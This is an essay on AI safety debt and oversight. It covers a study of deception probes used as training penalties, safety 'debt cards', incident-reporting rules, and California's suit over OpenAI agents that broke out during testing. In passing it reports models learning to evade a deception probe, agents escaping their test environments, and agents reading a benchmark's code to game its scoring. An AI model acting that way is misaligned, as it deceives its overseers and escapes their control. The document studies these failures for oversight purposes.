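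During training, a probe measured signs of deception in the model's activations, and a high score reduced the reward. Afterwards, the same probe scored each trained model's answers twice, once on the trained model's activations and once on the original model's activations for the same text. The second score is useful because training can change a model's activations until the probe no longer detects deception in them, and the original model has not had this training.

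Hochberg then selected models as a developer might, accepting only low probe scores.

| Selection | Runs left | Gap above 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| All runs with a penalty | 266 | 150 |
| Low score on the trained model | 119 | 75 |
| Low score on both models | 67 | 33 |

The second score was useful, since 42 of the 52 runs it removed had large gaps. But almost half of the runs that passed both checks still had a large gap, including 19 with gaps above 30 points, so a developer relying on the probe would have kept some of the worst models. They would also have thrown out some of the better ones, because the cutoff rejected 36 runs that training had kept especially close to the original model, all with gaps below 10 points.

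Penalties nevertheless seemed to help.

| Size of penalty | Runs with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| 1 | 46 of 86 (53%) |
| 3 | 31 of 90 (34%) |
| 10 | 13 of 90 (14%) |

This is evidence against the simple claim that penalties only teach models to hide. The runs don't test the two-monitor formula, though, because both scores came from one probe. Ordinary programming mistakes can also produce a gap. The hidden tests revealed failures that both probe scores missed, which is a good reason to test the behaviour itself wherever possible.

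### Debt cards

The results of such checks are useful only if somebody records them and decides what to do about them. In their *Position* paper on safety debt, Wallich and Douglas propose a register of *debt cards*, which link a developer's safety claims to the supporting evidence and the organisation's decisions.

One of their examples is a chatbot that gains tools. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot won't harm customers' data, and supports this with tests of a filter on ordinary conversations. It then connects the chatbot to customers' email and files. The filter works exactly as before, but the tests never covered actions, so the evidence no longer supports the claim. A card for this gap might look like this (the entries are invented):

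| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | The assistant will not delete or leak customers' data |
| Evidence | Filter tests on 10,000 conversations, none of them with tools |
| Gap | No test covers what the assistant does with email and files |
| Principal | Six weeks' work for four engineers, to build and test a check on actions |
| Interest | More customers depend on the tools each month, so a later redesign will break more products |
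| Exposure | The assistant could send out confidential files, which nobody can take back |
| Decision | Read-only access until the check passes its tests, with a review in 30 days |

To judge exposure, a developer also has to know whether it could stop the harm in time. Wallich and Douglas treat a harm as containable only if it takes longer than detection and response together:

time to harm > time to detect + time to respond

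A chatbot without tools might give a customer bad advice that takes two hours to carry out. If the company notices within 30 minutes and needs another 45 to warn the customer, the warning arrives in time. But a chatbot with tools can email a confidential file in five seconds, and even if the company detects this within one second, a response that takes 45 minutes is too late. The company has to block the action before it runs, or withhold the tool.

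Cards could reward root-cause fixes better than a count of incidents does. A temporary restriction lowers the exposure, but the principal stays on the card until someone does the work, and whoever closes the gap can show that they did. However, because the debt depends on what the developer claims, the developer can also remove a card by withdrawing the claim. For example, telling customers not to use the assistant with confidential files may be honest, but it doesn't change how the assistant behaves.

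Some of these costs are impossible to estimate. A card can still list a wide range or "unknown", which distinguishes that gap from one that needs six weeks of ordinary engineering to fix. Either entry is better than an invented precise number.

A more practical worry is that a large company could fill in hundreds of cards and change nothing. Limiting the register to gaps behind actual safety claims would keep it shorter, and requiring a decision on every card would make it harder to file a card and then ignore it.

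Self-reporting is the hardest problem to solve. Companies may leave out their most embarrassing gaps, and even well-meaning people report less than they should. Hochberg cites a 2000 review that estimated that 50% to 96% of adverse events in medicine went unreported. Cards give outsiders a starting point, since anyone can ask for the evidence behind a published safety claim. But this works only if outsiders are allowed to see the register, and no card will list a gap the developer hasn't noticed.

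### What incident reports must include

Governments could require developers to explain what went wrong and what they did about it. The rules in Europe, California and New York differ considerably on this.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models applies to companies that sign it. *AI Act Documents* reproduces its safety chapter. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws for developers of the most advanced models. AGORA's database of AI legislation includes the text of SB 53 as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Senate published the RAISE Act bill.

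| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Cause | Required, but not in the first report | Not required | Not required |
| Remedy | Required from the first report | Not required | Not required |
| Updates | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days | Optional | Optional |

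Both state laws also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Otherwise, the required reports need only include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could meet these requirements without looking for the cause.

Many incidents would not meet the California law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which, in AGORA's text, generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The July 2026 break-in may well fall outside this definition.

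New York could still require more. Its law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets a new state office add reporting requirements, potentially including "post-critical safety incident information", according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Rules about causes and remedies would fit there. But the final law, unlike earlier drafts, does not require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office would therefore have to rely heavily on what developers chose to tell it.

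The European code is much better on causes. It requires a root cause analysis that describes the outputs behind the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. Companies must also report patterns connected to the incident, such as near misses.

Even so, the code does not require a root-cause fix. An incident counts as "resolved" once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related risks. A new filter might be enough. The company could also end its analysis after finding that the filter missed a user's prompt, without examining why the model answered it.

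Hochberg suggests reporting whether a patch penalised the failure or removed its cause, and whether an independent monitor later confirmed the correction. Adding those two items to all three sets of rules would take little effort and would make it harder to present a patch as a root-cause fix. He wants the reports to go to an independent body and to leave out details that would help a model evade its monitors. Leaving out those details is sensible, since the agents in the July incident read a benchmark's paper and code to work out how it scored them.

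### Root-cause analysis in hospitals

Hospitals have used root cause analysis to investigate serious accidents for years, and the results suggest that requiring an analysis is not enough. *Are Root Cause Analyses Recommendations Effective and Sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) examined 227 analyses from public health services in Victoria, Australia, and graded their 1,137 recommendations on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

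Strong measures on this scale change the equipment or surroundings so that the mistake is hard to make. For example, removing concentrated potassium from a ward prevents anyone there from injecting it by accident. Weak measures, such as warnings, new policies and further training, depend on people remembering to do better. Only 8% of the recommendations were strong, while 44% were medium and 48% weak, and 72% of the analyses contained no strong recommendation.

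*Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 root cause analyses from eight years at an American academic hospital. Training was the most common type of solution, at 20%, and reinforcing an existing policy made up another 15%. Several kinds of accident happened again despite repeated analyses.

The scale grades measures by type, not by how many accidents each one prevented, so some "weak" measures may have worked well. Investigators have obvious reasons to choose weak measures, since the team can usually issue a reminder without asking for a budget or redesigning another department's equipment.

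A line in a system prompt is the closest AI equivalent to a reminder to hospital staff. Preventing a coding agent from changing the tests that score it is more like removing potassium from the ward so that staff can't give it by mistake. The comparison doesn't hold for retraining, because retraining a model can change what produced the behaviour, whereas retraining a nurse leaves the ward as it was. A regulator who receives a root cause analysis should therefore ask what kind of measure it led to.

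### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can also change a developer's incentives. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices. It also says OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

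California called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it is working on misaligned behaviour and that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), far less than the millions of dollars that outside experts estimated OpenAI's investigation cost in computing. The total could be much higher if violations were counted by the number of customers misled. The state also seeks any profits from the alleged violations and court orders to end the practices, which could matter more than the fines.

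A successful suit would make OpenAI bear more of the harm it causes to others, which would give it more reason to fix the root cause. But the remedy might still favour a quick patch, because a court can easily check whether a company has isolated its test machines, while it is much harder to check whether training has stopped rewarding agents for breaking out of them.

The risk of lawsuits could either encourage or discourage the search for causes. A company that knows about a fault and leaves it in place is in a worse position if it is sued, so it has a reason to fix what it finds, but also a reason not to look or not to keep records. A register of debt cards could be very useful to opposing lawyers. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by giving some protection to people who report near misses, and AI regulators could try the same.

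The suit is more helpful on disclosure. The complaint argues that transparency would allow such incidents to be "analyzed and prevented" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If companies lose more by hiding incidents than by explaining them, outsiders will at least have some information to analyse.

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead called for laws requiring leading AI companies to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The government could block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

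Because every leading company would have to wait, none would lose customers to a rival by using the time to investigate a fault. Sixty to 90 days could be enough to trace a faulty reward and repeat the later stages of training, but not for every fault, since OpenAI took several months to trace even the goblins. A company could also spend the whole time adding filters instead of looking for the cause.

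If the government can block training, its requirements for approval would determine whether companies are rewarded for finding the cause of a problem. If a company only needs good scores on known tests, it will do best by patching whatever those tests detect. Evaluators inside the companies could go beyond those tests by running the model without its patches, choosing settings the developer hasn't seen, and keeping a monitor out of training.

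David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control. His concern has some basis, because large companies can pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than small ones. Limiting the rules to the most advanced models would reduce that problem. It would also help if the evaluators were independent of the companies and could publish their findings, including cases where a company had suppressed a behaviour without finding its cause.
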